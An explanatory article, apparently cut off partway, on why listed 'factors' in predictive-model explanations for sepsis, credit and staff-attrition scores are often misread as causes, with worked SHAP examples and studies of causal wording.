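# How causal wording in AI explanations affects trust and decisions in healthcare, finance and management

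## What does an explanation of an AI decision tell its reader?

Predictive models are computer programs that estimate how likely something is to happen to a particular person, such as a patient developing sepsis, a borrower defaulting or an employee resigning. Hospitals, lenders and employers use these estimates to decide whom to examine first, whom to lend to and whom to try to keep. Many of the models are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step, so software companies often attach an explanation to each estimate, usually a short list of the things that counted towards it. The list may be headed "reasons", "key factors" or "drivers", which are words people use for causes. But most of the models have learned only which things tend to occur together, so a reader who takes the list as causes may try to change the wrong thing.

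Suppose a department head opens an employee's record and sees a panel that reads "Risk of leaving: 34%" and lists three main factors: four years in the same grade, a small pay rise and six sickness absences last year. The panel is fictional, but Oracle's *How Voluntary Termination Is Predicted*, a help page for the company's personnel software, lists time in grade, latest salary increase and number of sickness absences among the inputs. It also describes a display of the predicted risk and each factor's relative contribution. Each input is called a feature. The outcome is whether the employee eventually leaves, and the score is the model's prediction of that outcome, here 34%.

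### How the model arrives at a score

To produce the 34%, the software needs records of past employees, including whether each of them resigned. A fitting procedure combines the features into scores, compares the scores with what happened, and adjusts the combination until the scores match the outcomes as closely as possible. Oracle's software looks for patterns that separate people who left by choice from everyone else and applies them to current staff. If many people in one job and department have resigned, a colleague in the same job there may get a higher score. According to Oracle's *How Predictive Model Accuracy is Measured*, the software builds the model on about 70% of the past records and tests it on the remaining 30%.

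In this procedure, a feature is useful if it helps to tell people who resign from people who stay, whether or not it causes anyone to resign. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues give an example with simulated customers of a subscription product in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. Their model predicts a higher chance of renewal for customers who report more bugs. In the simulation, people who need the product use it heavily, so they find and report more bugs, and they also renew. A finance team can use this pattern to forecast next year's revenue even though bugs don't cause renewals. A team trying to keep more customers would be wrong to conclude from it that adding bugs would help.

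The second team wants to intervene by setting a variable to a chosen value, but the model was fitted only to values the variable happened to have. The fitted pattern holds as long as people keep behaving as they did in the records, and an intervention may change that behavior. Statisticians have long distinguished prediction from causal explanation. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2011) reserves the term "explanatory modeling" for the use of statistical models to test causal explanations. By that standard, the panel on the department head's screen explains a score but not the resignation.

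### The forms an explanation takes

The most common form of explanation in research is feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the score. Software usually draws the shares as bars, with features that raised the score pointing one way and features that lowered it pointing the other. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, starts from the model's average prediction and uses a rule from game theory to divide the gap between that average and a person's score among the features. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a rejected loan applicant who learns from such an attribution that income contributed most to the decision and credit card debt contributed nothing. The applicant now knows what the rejection was based on, but the bars don't show what to do next.

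A counterfactual explanation comes closer to an instruction, because it states how the inputs would have to differ for the model to give another result. In an example from *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022), the system would have offered Tom a loan had he earned at least £30,000. Such statements offer recourse, meaning something a person can do to reverse an unfavourable decision, but they leave out a lot. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old who has $4,000 in her account and learns that she needs $14,000. She earns a little more, saves for two years and applies again. Her plan assumes that the model will treat her the same way when she is 34 and earns more, and that a balance above $14,000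 would work as well as exactly $14,000. With some models none of these assumptions holds, and she cannot tell from the statement whether the bank uses such a model.

Credit scoring uses an older form of explanation, the reason code, which is a short standard phrase giving an applicant the reason for a low score or a refusal of credit. myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*, a consumer page from the company behind the FICO credit score, gives code 14 as an example, "length of time accounts have been established". Applicants normally get four codes, listed in order of influence, and a fifth if recent credit inquiries lowered the score but were not among the top four factors. US law generally requires lenders to send the main factors to people they turn down. Borrowers with excellent scores are sometimes surprised to get codes too. They get them because a code identifies a factor on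 which the score fell short of the maximum points, and nearly every score falls short on at least one.

Explanations can also be written summaries. Salesforce's *Get Started with Predictions* describes a tool that turns a model's raw output into readable text, and *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) lists several research systems, including XAIstories and Explingo, that convert SHAP shares into prose. Unlike a bar in a chart, a sentence needs words to link a factor to the prediction, so the person or program writing it must choose between "goes with", "contributed to" and "because". "Goes with" is associational and "because" is causal, though the underlying numbers may be identical.

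### Three claims in one line

A reader can take three different claims from a factor listed in an explanation. The first is that the factor affected the model's score. The second is that what the factor measures causes the outcome in the real world. The third is that changing what the factor measures would improve the outcome.

| What the screen shows | Claim about the model | Claim about the world | Claim about action |
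|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: high sepsis risk, low blood pressure | Low blood pressure raised the sepsis score | Low blood pressure is bringing on the sepsis | Raising the pressure would prevent the sepsis |
| Lending: low credit score, short account history | The short history lowered the credit score | Having new accounts makes people miss payments | Letting the accounts age would make this borrower likelier to repay |
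| Staffing: high risk of leaving, sickness absences | The absences raised the risk score | Taking sick leave makes people resign | Cutting sick leave would keep this employee |

In the medical row, the first claim can be true even though the second reverses cause and effect. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, lowers blood pressure. Drugs that raise blood pressure may be urgently needed, but they don't treat the infection. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, uses this case and observes that a clinician will naturally turn the listed factor into a story about the patient. The method, in CHAI's words, "explains the model, not the world". The story may well be right, but if so, it is because the clinician knows how sepsis works.

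The other two rows go wrong for a different reason. An employee may take more sick leave because of a long illness or an unbearable manager, and either could also lead to a resignation. The absences are then a proxy, a feature that predicts the outcome because it is correlated with a cause but is not itself a cause. Pressing the employee to take fewer sick days does nothing about the illness or the manager, and could plausibly make the employee leave sooner. New accounts may also be a proxy, if people short of money open more of them.

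The first claim can be true even if the other two are false, because it concerns only the model's calculation. Anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model. Checking a claim about the world or about action takes an experiment, or data together with defensible assumptions about what causes what. *FADO* (2026), which introduces a method for estimating causal explanations, similarly distinguishes predictive attribution, which concerns the features a model uses, from causal attribution, which concerns the features worth intervening on. Even a true claim about the world does not guarantee a useful action. Age contributes to heart disease, but no one can lower it. Low pay may well lead people to quit, but a pay rise will come too late for someone who has already signed a contract elsewhere.

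A rejected loan applicant mostly wants a different decision from the same model, so much of what she needs from an explanation depends only on how the model scores applicants. If the model gives higher scores to people with older accounts, waiting may raise her score, and so be good advice, whether or not it makes her more likely to repay.

Even about the model, a feature attribution supports only a narrow claim, that the method assigned a feature a certain share of one score under its own accounting rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects sentences from published applied papers that no standard attribution method supports without strong further assumptions, such as that a feature "caused the prediction" or that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. Günther and colleagues show how easily a careful reader can make the second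 mistake. A doctor sees a chart in which older patients have larger SHAP values for age, and concludes that the model would give a particular 43-year-old a higher risk at 53. Where the effect of age depends on other features, the predicted risk can fall instead.

Software companies move freely between the claims. On one help page, Oracle selects features "most likely to show a correlation" with resignation, then promises managers the "likely causes" of potential problems, then suggests changes to "grade or location" to reduce the risk. The panel in Salesforce's *Predict and Improve Outcomes* shows the prediction, the top predictors and suggested improvements side by side. Salesforce ties the improvements to variables that users "can possibly control", but a variable can be easy to control and have no effect on the outcome. Qualtrics' *Employee retention software* shows a predicted flight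 risk next to "top attrition drivers". A model fitted to associations is weak evidence for the implied advice, although some of it may be sound, and promotions probably do keep some people. Managers can't tell from these product descriptions which suggestions have better support.

### Two kinds of over-trust

Over-trust means believing or relying on a system, or its explanation, more than its accuracy or content warrants. One form is accepting a wrong prediction, as when a doctor treats a patient for sepsis because of a false alarm. Another is drawing a wrong causal conclusion from a correct prediction. For example, a model may correctly predict that an employee is about to leave and correctly report that absences raised the score, but the manager assumes the absences are causing the departure and restricts sick leave. A more accurate model would help prevent the first error but not the second,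 and a good track record might even lead managers to trust the list of factors more than they should.

A model can also be right for the wrong reason. CHAI shows a brain scan that a model correctly classified as cancer, although the explanation method revealed that the model had relied on the eyeball instead of the tumour. Here the explanation is useful because it gives the reader grounds to trust the model less.

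Researchers measure over-trust in several ways, and these do not all measure the same thing. The simplest is a questionnaire in which people rate their trust in the system, their confidence or the usefulness of the advice. These ratings record an attitude, whereas *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour. The two can differ, since someone who doubts a system may still follow its advice to save time.

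Behavioural measures therefore track decisions. In the usual set-up, a participant makes a judgement alone, sees the system's advice and may then revise the judgement. Experimenters measure how often the final answer agrees with the advice, how often the participant switched to it or, for numerical estimates, how far the answer moved. Agreement alone is ambiguous, because the participant may have reached the same answer before seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting advice that is wrong.

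All of these behavioural measures assess the participant's answer to the prediction task. Some compare it only with the advice, and others also compare it with the actual outcome, so none of them detects the second kind of over-trust. A manager who accepts a correct forecast that an employee will resign does not count as over-relying on the system, whatever the manager then does about sick leave.

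An experimenter who wants to detect a wrong causal conclusion has to ask about causes or actions. Tešić and Hahn ask about a fictional friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. For each of nine features, participants rate from 0 to 100 whether people who have it tend to earn more, and separately whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of earning more. Renting a penthouse suggests that someone has a high salary but is very unlikely to raise it, so a participant who distinguishes prediction from causation should give it a high first rating and a low second one. If an explanation raises the second rating without changing the first, it has probably changed a belief about causes. Participants might also give a low second rating because they think Tom lacks the time or money, so some of the questions tell them to assume he has both. Recommending something to a fictional friend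 is also much easier than spending a real department's budget on it.

### Who reads the explanation, and what for

The harm done by a causal misreading depends on what the reader wants from the explanation. The people who build a model mostly want to find its faults, and a claim about the model is often enough for that. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data scientists and data analysts from domain experts such as clinicians, and places the problem at the hand-off between them. Engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent rationale. The experts who must make a decision want to know how the prediction would change under an intervention they could carry out, so the list can mislead them even if nothing in it is false.

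A clinician wants to know whether to believe a model's score for a patient and what to do if it is right. Epic, which makes hospital records software, says that its visual aids and notification text help users understand "the factors considered" in a prediction. That wording describes only the model, so it bears on whether to believe the score. Loan applicants want to know what would get them the loan, and myFICO encourages them to use reason codes "as a guide" to what is affecting their credit.

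Managers want to know which employees might leave and what would persuade them to stay. According to Oracle's *View Explanations for predictions of Sales machine learning models*, users of the sales version of its software can see the top factors and act to "mitigate" the negative ones. According to a data sheet for the personnel product, managers can use "what if" modelling to take "corrective action". If the tool only runs changed inputs through the same predictive model, a manager can enter a higher grade or fewer absences and see the risk score fall without learning whether those changes would make the employee stay.

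## When is it a mistake to read a listed factor as a cause?

A manager would need to know why people with many absences resign to judge whether fewer absences would keep an employee from resigning. Standard attribution methods don't provide that information because they use only the model and a set of past records. SHAP is a good example because you can do its arithmetic by hand in small cases.

### The Shapley formula

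The game-theory rule behind SHAP is the Shapley value, which divides what a group earns together among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. The share of employee $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

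$D$ is the set of all employees and $|D|$ is the number of employees. $S$ is any group without employee $i$, including the empty group, and $v(S)$ is the profit that group makes on its own. The bracket on the right is the extra profit when $i$ joins the group. We add this up over every possible group, using the fraction as each group's weight. If the employees arrive one at a time in random order, the weight is the chance that the people already there when $i$ arrives are exactly the group $S$. (The exclamation marks are factorials, which count orderings, so $3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$.) So $\phi_i$ is the average extra profit that $i$ brings over all orders of arrival.

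For a predictive model, the features replace the employees and the score replaces the profit. $v(S)$ becomes the model's average score when only the features in $S$ are known. If no features are known, $v(S)$ is the average score over everybody, and if all of them are known, it is the person's own score.

Most fitted models can't run with blanks, so the software has to fill in values for the unknown features, and the shares depend on the method it uses. The method makes no difference when there is only one feature, so the example below starts with that case.

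### Late bills and hidden distress

Suppose 20% of a lender's borrowers are in financial distress that the lender can't see. Of these, 40% default, against 5% of the rest, so 12% default overall. Distress also leads people to pay their utility bills late: 90% of distressed borrowers do, and 10% of the others. Paying a utility bill late has no effect of its own on default. Among 1,000 borrowers, the numbers look like this:

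| | Borrowers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed, pays late | 180 | 72 |
| Distressed, pays on time | 20 | 8 |
| Not distressed, pays late | 80 | 4 |
| Not distressed, pays on time | 720 | 36 |

The lender fits a model that predicts default from late payment alone. Of the 260 late payers, 76 default, so the model predicts 29.2% for late payers. Of the other 740 borrowers, 44 default, so it predicts 5.9% for them. No model could do better with this one feature. Because there is only one feature, the SHAP formula has a single term, for the empty group, with a weight of 1. SHAP therefore attributes 17.2 points of a late payer's score to late payment, which is the 29.2% prediction minus the overall default rate of 12%.

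A distressed borrower sees "late utility payment: +17.2 points" and sets up automatic bill payment. The next payment arrives on time, and the score falls to 5.9%. The borrower is as short of money as before, and the true risk is still 40%. If every borrower did the same, the model would predict 59 defaults per 1,000 borrowers, but 120 would default.

The 80 late payers who aren't distressed may just be forgetful. Their true risk is 5%, but the model puts it at 29.2%, and automatic payment would bring their score close to the true risk. The same advice would make a distressed late payer's score less accurate, even though both get the same explanation.

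The 17.2 can be misread even as a claim about the model. Switching a borrower from late to on time lowers the model's score by 23.3 points, not 17.2. SHAP reports a smaller number because it compares the borrower with the average of all borrowers, including late payers, rather than with someone who pays on time.

### An exact copy of the feature

Suppose the lender buys the same payment record from two suppliers, so its data contain late payment and an exact copy of it. The fitted model uses the original and gives the copy no weight. How much importance should an explanation assign to the copy?

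There are two common ways of filling in unknown features, and they give different answers. Conditional SHAP, also called observational, fills them in with values that fit the known ones. If the copy reads "late", the original must read "late" too. Interventional SHAP draws the unknown values from borrowers in general and ignores what is already known. The average scores for a late payer are then as follows:

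| What is known | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| The copy only | 29.2% | 12.0% |
| The original only | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Both | 29.2% | 29.2% |

Two features can be added in only two orders, and each order has a weight of one half. In the conditional version, the copy contributes 17.2 points if it is added before the original and nothing if it is added after, so the copy and the original each get 8.6 points. In the interventional version, the copy contributes nothing in either order, so the original gets all 17.2. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, derive the same equal split algebraically for a linear model that uses only one of two correlated features.

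An analyst who saw only the conditional result might conclude that the lender scores people on the copy. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) report a similar result with real data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They fitted a linear model to health survey records of 25,535 Americans to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit, whereas conditional SHAP gave it a visible share and reduced the shares of the features the model did use. This happened because body mass index is correlated with waist circumference, so knowing it narrows the likely values of inputs the model uses.

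A drawback of the interventional version is that, to work out what the copy adds, it has to run the model on borrowers who are late according to one supplier and on time according to the other. No such borrowers exist, and a flexible model's predictions for them could be anything. The conditional version avoids these unrealistic cases. It can also be useful because it credits features the model doesn't use. If a lender has removed a protected characteristic from its model and conditional SHAP still gives that characteristic a large share, the model may be picking it up through proxies.

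Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. To test this for credit, they fitted a model of default to data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by their shares, then set them to average values one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking, which is good evidence that interventional SHAP finds the inputs that move a score. The researchers changed only the data given to the model, so the test did not measure whether changing applicants' actual finances would change their risk of default.

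The name "interventional" is easy to misunderstand. Chen, Covert and colleagues prefer "marginal", because the interventions change the values fed into the model, not the things those values measure. In the lender's case, interventional SHAP correctly identifies the original late-payment feature as the one the model uses, but it still credits late payment with 17.2 points even though late payment has no effect on default.

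Neither conditional nor interventional SHAP can show why two features are correlated. Heskes and colleagues constructed four cases in which two features have exactly the same correlation for different reasons. The first feature causes the second (as season affects temperature), the second causes the first, a hidden factor causes both, or each causes the other. Each version of SHAP gives the same shares in all four cases. Telling the cases apart takes information from outside the data, so some newer methods have the user supply a causal diagram.

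Interventional SHAP can also miss a real cause. If a model of bicycle rentals uses temperature but not season, season gets no credit, even though it strongly affects temperature. A factor missing from the list may therefore still matter.

### Other ways to get the cause wrong

In the late-payment example, a hidden cause produces both the feature and the outcome. Other patterns lead to the same mistake but need different remedies.

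The simplest mistake is to take an effect for a cause, as with low blood pressure in sepsis. Zhao and Hastie (2019) give a classroom example in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*. Suppose that studying longer raises a student's grade. A teacher can fit a model that predicts hours of study from grades, and it may predict very well. The grade is an important feature in that model, but adding a few points to everyone's grade would not change how long anyone had studied. The same problem arises in risk models whenever someone records a feature after the trouble has begun. For example, an employee who has decided to leave may stop volunteering for projects, and "few recent projects" will then look like a reason for leaving.

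Colliders, which are variables that two others both influence, are harder to spot. Selecting people by a collider, or adjusting for it in a model, can create an association between the two influences where there was none. This can happen in lenders' repayment records, because they normally cover only the applicants who got a loan. Suppose half of all applicants have savings and half have a long-held job, and the two are unrelated. Savings cut the chance of default from 10% to 2%, and the job makes no difference. The lender approves anyone who has at least one of them. Among approved borrowers with a long-held job, half have savings, so 6% default. Everyone approved without such a job must have savings, so only 2% of them default.

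A model fitted to job tenure in these records will give applicants with a steady job a higher risk score, and the attribution will correctly show that the job raised the score. Among all applicants, however, the default rate is 6% with or without a steady job. The approval decision is the collider here. Because it is not a listed feature, even a careful reader of the explanation is unlikely to notice it.

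Suppressor variables are features that have little or no association with the outcome but still improve a prediction because they correct another feature. For example, doctors check the kidneys by measuring creatinine in the blood, which rises when the kidneys fail but is also higher in muscular people. Suppose muscle mass has nothing to do with kidney disease. A model that predicts kidney failure from creatinine will still do better if it also has muscle mass, because it can then discount muscular patients' high readings. For a given creatinine reading, more muscle means a lower score, so an attribution may list muscle mass as lowering the risk. A patient could easily take this as advice to lift weights, but extra muscle would not help the kidneys. It would also raise the creatinine reading, so it might not even lower the score.

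With real data, it is often hard to tell whether an odd sign comes from this kind of correction or from something else. In the mortality model of Chen, Janizek and colleagues, a larger waist and higher blood pressure both lower the predicted risk of death, but aiming for either would not be plausible medical advice. The shares are consistent with serious illness making people thinner and lowering their blood pressure, but also with age already accounting for most of the harm and the other two features making small adjustments to it.

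Zhao and Hastie describe a reversal in a well-known set of data on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. In the raw figures, prices rise with distance from the main employment centres. After a model accounts for the other recorded features, the trend reverses very near the centre, where being closer adds value. They suggest that urban districts may have more crime, which lowers prices. If so, the raw trend includes the effect that a central location has on prices through crime, which the adjusted trend leaves out. Someone who sees only "distance to centre" in a list of factors can't tell whether its number is closer to the raw trend or the adjusted one.

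Reading a listed factor as a cause may be most dangerous when the data hide the effect of treatment. Zhao and Hastie recount how Caruana and colleagues (2015) built several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned rules from hospital records, including a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it arose because existing policy was to admit asthmatics with pneumonia directly to intensive care, where better care lowered their death rate.

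The rule correctly predicts what happens to asthmatics under that policy. But if a hospital used it to decide who could safely go home, it would remove the treatment that made the rule true. The same thing can happen in management. If managers have for years offered bonuses to the people they most feared losing, the records may show that employees urgently flagged as likely to leave tend to stay. More accurate data wouldn't help in either case, because what people did in response to the risk is missing.

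### What no attribution method can do

Some of these difficulties would remain even if readers made claims only about the model and not about the world. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that, for any reasonably flexible class of models, any attribution method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at questions about how the model behaves. A method is complete if its shares add up to the gap between the person's score and the baseline. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, the shares for that model are the sums of theirs. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method common with neural networks.

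Consider two models that predict risk from income alone. Both predict a 20% risk for an applicant who earns £40,000, and both predict 12% on average. SHAP gives income a share of 8 percentage points in each model, because with one feature the share is the prediction minus the average. Yet if the applicant earned slightly more, the predicted risk could fall in one model and rise in the other. Using the share to guess the direction of the change is therefore no better than chance.

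This problem doesn't arise if the model is linear, because the interventional share is then the feature's slope multiplied by the person's distance from the average, and anyone who knows that distance can recover the slope. Neural networks and most other modern models aren't linear. The theorems show that SHAP's output alone gives no guarantee, not that SHAP fails on every model. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on suitably changed inputs. For example, to find out whether a higher income would lower this applicant's score, one can enter a higher income and compare the two scores.

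Attribution can fail even for simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replies to Bilodeau and colleagues with its own impossibility result, which needs only very simple functions and a single group of correlated features. It also shows that attribution works better when it gives shares to groups of features instead of single ones. In the lender's data, late payment and its copy together get 17.2 points under either version of SHAP, so the two versions no longer disagree, but the group is no more a cause of default than its members are.

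Correlated features also make rankings unreliable, including any on-screen list of "top factors". In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are collinear, meaning that one closely tracks another, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at the same time. They checked the mathematics with the proof assistant Lean. They also show that chance decides which feature in a collinear pair ranks higher. In the lender's case, the fitting procedure could just as well have used the copy and dropped the original, and the top factor would then have had a different name. They propose averaging SHAP values over many fitted models. If half the models use the original record and half use the copy, the two tie at 8.6 points each.

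A small share can also mislead. Cancer trials have long lists of eligibility criteria, and doctors have wondered whether they could admit more patients by dropping some. Liu and colleagues examined this in a 2021 *Nature* study, summarized in the *Appendix* (2022) to a section of a medical informatics yearbook, using the records of 61,094 patients with advanced lung cancer. Their software, Trial Pathfinder, re-created past trials under different criteria and computed the hazard ratio, which compares the death rate under the treatment with the rate in the comparison group. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* describes a criterion's Shapley value here as the average change in the hazard ratio from adding that criterion to every possible combination of the others.

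In a passage quoted by Bilodeau and colleagues, the study takes Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a criterion has no effect. But a Shapley value is an average, so it can be zero when a criterion's effects cancel out. Suppose there are only two criteria, and one of them lowers the hazard ratio by 0.10 when applied alone and raises it by 0.10 when added to the other. Its Shapley value is zero, but dropping it would change the trial's result whether or not the other criterion is used.

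Liu and colleagues also estimated what would happen if trials loosened their criteria together. The pool of eligible patients more than doubled, and the hazard ratio changed by only about 0.05 on average. That finding doesn't depend on reading individual Shapley values correctly. A trial designer who wanted to drop one criterion because its Shapley value was near zero would have weaker evidence, and should run the comparison with and without that criterion.

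### When the causal reading is justified

Listed factors are sometimes causes. Zhao and Hastie set out the conditions for interpreting a predictive model causally. They start with the partial dependence plot, a popular chart that shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw it, the software gives everyone in the data the same value of that feature, leaves their other features unchanged, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. The formula happens to be identical to one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from ordinary records. Pearl's formula is valid only if the other features meet a condition called the back-door criterion.

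Under the back-door criterion, the other features in the model must not be effects of the feature in question. Together they must also block every "back-door path", which roughly means that they account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome. Including every available feature does not guarantee that the criterion is met, because adding a collider (a variable that two others both affect) can open a path that was closed.

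The lender's model fails because distress is a common cause and nobody recorded it. Suppose the lender measures distress and refits the model. It now predicts 40% for distressed borrowers and 5% for the others, whether they pay late or not. The average prediction is 12% whether the software sets everyone to "late" or to "on time", so the chart is correctly flat. Interventional SHAP also gives late payment zero points. Conditional SHAP, applied to a distressed late payer, still gives it 8.6 points, because late payment remains a clue to distress. So even when the model contains everything it should, the version of SHAP the software uses matters for a causal reading.

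Zhao and Hastie end with three requirements for a causal interpretation: a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to judge whether the back-door criterion holds, and a suitable chart. Their analysis of air pollution in the Boston data shows how demanding the second requirement is. They assume that pollution doesn't cause any of the other recorded features, which is reasonable for features like the number of rooms, and that those features cover all the common causes of pollution and house prices. Under those assumptions, their charts suggest that pollution makes little difference to prices until it passes a certain level, when prices drop. They still don't claim to have found a causal effect. An unrecorded common cause could have produced the drop, and they say that such charts should not replace a randomized experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

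The criterion also has to be checked separately for each feature. The same housing model may support a causal reading for pollution but not for distance to the centre, because location affects crime and crime is among the features held fixed. A bar chart of attributions lists both without distinguishing them. Even in the best case, someone has to decide for each factor whether the other features are the right ones to hold fixed. An automatic heading such as "drivers" is applied without this check.

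Some evidence suggests that attributions can find true causes when conditions are good. In another experiment, Chen, Janizek and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and added their values and some noise to create an artificial "drug response". They then fitted a model and ranked the genes by their SHAP shares. Both versions of SHAP found the 40 genes much more reliably than a random ordering, and conditional SHAP did better than interventional SHAP. The model used only a few genes from each correlated group, and conditional SHAP also gave credit to the genes in those groups that the model had not used.

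This is useful for a biologist deciding which genes to test in the laboratory, and a few false leads do little harm. But the researchers had made sure that the response couldn't affect the genes and that no hidden factor affected both. Neither condition is guaranteed in credit records or personnel files, and employers don't usually test a lead experimentally before acting on it.

### Are explanation questions causal anyway?

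One response is that explaining a model can't be separated from explaining the world, because anyone who wants an explanation wants causes. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) argues that researchers disagree about explanation methods because they have neglected a causal model of the system in question, which would settle the disagreement. The paper sorts explanation questions into those about the data, how the model works and particular decisions, and argues that all of them are causal. For example, "Why are most successful applicants male?" concerns causes in the world, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" concerns what would happen if the applicant did something differently.

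Much of this argument is right. Even the modest claim that late payment raised the score is causal, since it implies that changing the input would have changed the output. "Your score is high because you paid late" is true. But Karimi's framework separates such claims from claims about the world and uses a different causal model for each, so the argument doesn't justify reading attributions as causes in the world. If anything, it raises the standard an explanation has to meet.

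The formal part of the argument is less helpful in practice. Karimi proves that access to the true causal model is enough to answer all of these questions. But the paper defines a correct answer as the one the true causal model gives, so the result follows almost directly from the definition. The theorem also assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes, which excludes the lender's problem. Karimi accepts that the true model is hard to obtain and complains, reasonably as a point about research priorities, that the field hardly tries. But a loan officer with a list of factors and no causal model still has to decide what to tell the applicant.

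In *Position*, a paper about research on the inner workings of language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions to set out more specifically what kind of evidence supports what kind of claim. The questions rise from whether two things go together, to what happens on average if someone changes one of them, to whether a change would have made a difference in a particular case. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next level up. They find that specialists in their own field often report associations in the language of interventions, so managers and borrowers probably confuse the two as well.

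At the bottom of this ladder, the lender's records show that late payers default more often. To learn whether automatic bill payment reduces defaults, the lender would have to give it to some borrowers and not to others. In the example above, this trial would find no effect. An applicant might instead ask, "Would I have been a safer borrower if I had paid on time?" Even the trial could not answer that without further assumptions, because it would measure only an average effect. Most people who read explanations of individual predictions have questions like the applicant's.

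## What do words such as "because", "reason" and "factor" lead readers to infer?

A rejected loan applicant can't run a trial of automatic bill payment and usually can't inspect the lender's model, so her conclusions about late payment depend largely on her existing beliefs and the words printed beside it. Psychologists and linguists have tested what people infer from such words, but nearly always in sentences about scientific findings, not AI predictions. These experiments are still a good place to start, because the cautious phrases scientists use, such as "associated with", are also the obvious choice for a software company that wants to avoid causal claims.

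### "Associated with"

*Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (Gershman and Ullman, 2023) tested what this phrase conveys on its own by using made-up words, so that prior knowledge could not affect the answers. In the first study, 200 online participants read sentences such as "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben" and chose whether it was more likely that Themaglin causes Pneuben or that Pneuben causes Themaglin. Half of them saw letters instead of made-up words. If readers think the sentence reports only an association, they have no reason to prefer either answer, so the choices should split about evenly. In a second study, another 200 participants read similar sentences, most of which mentioned a risk or a probability. The table shows the share of answers that chose the first thing in the sentence as the cause.

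| Sentence | Made-up words | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| A is associated with B (first study) | 23% | 38% |
| A is associated with a higher risk of B | 87% | 84% |
| A is associated with a lower risk of B | 94% | 87% |
| A is associated with a higher probability of B | 88% | 86% |
| A is associated with a lower probability of B | 89% | 82% |

An explanation of a risk score can easily take the form of the second row, as in "frequent absence is associated with a higher risk of leaving". Yet the association gives no mathematical reason to prefer one direction, because if B is more likely when A is present, then A is also more likely when B is present. In the late-payment example, late payers default about five times as often as other borrowers (29% against 6%), and defaulters are about three times as likely as other borrowers to have paid late (63% against 21%). Gershman and Ullman accept that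 their participants may have been guessing which of two such increases was larger, rather than inferring a cause. Participants may also have read "A" as "doing A", which already suggests an intervention.

A forced choice could also push people into a causal answer they don't believe. In a third study, 100 new participants could also answer that a third factor was causally related to both things and that the two were not directly related. For the sentences about risk and probability, people still typically answered that the first thing causes the second. For plain "associated with", most people chose the new option, but 47% still answered that one thing causes the other. No option said that the sentence doesn't settle the matter, so the study can't show how many readers would have suspended judgement.

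Oddly, the top row of the table shows that most participants took "A is associated with B" to imply that B causes A. In the second study, answers to this plain sentence split about evenly. Gershman and Ullman suspect that the more causal-sounding sentences around it made participants read it more carefully. After the third study, they tentatively added that many people who answered "B causes A" in the second study were protesting at having to choose. Neither suggestion explains the result of the first study, in which participants saw only plain sentences.

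Lassiter and Franke (2024), in *The rationality of inferring causation from correlational language*, found the same reversal and showed that it depends on grammar. When participants read "A is associated with B", 68% chose B as the cause, but when they read "A and B are associated", only 30% did. Lassiter and Franke propose that people take a sentence to be about its grammatical subject, and so read "A is associated with B" as an answer to "What causes A?" In "A and B", people may expect the cause to come first, as it does in "cause and effect". The results of a follow-up experiment, which used sentences beginning "Speaking of A" or "Speaking of B", did not match the theory's predictions, so the explanation is still uncertain.

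Even a little knowledge about the things a sentence describes can influence readers more than word order does. When a sentence called one of the two things a drug, almost 90% of participants chose the drug as the cause, whether it came first or second. Word order still mattered when the sentence called one of them a disease. In that case, 83% treated the disease as the effect if it came first, and about half did if it came second. Blood pressure, income and sick leave are familiar, so people reading explanations that mention them probably rely more on what they already know than on word order.

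### Stronger and weaker words

*How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines, such as "being breast fed makes children behave better", by how far one thing caused the other. Participants read direct statements such as "makes" and "increases" as the most causal, followed by "can make" and "can increase". They read "might cause", "linked" and "associated with" as the least causal and did not consistently distinguish between them, although only "might cause" mentions a cause.

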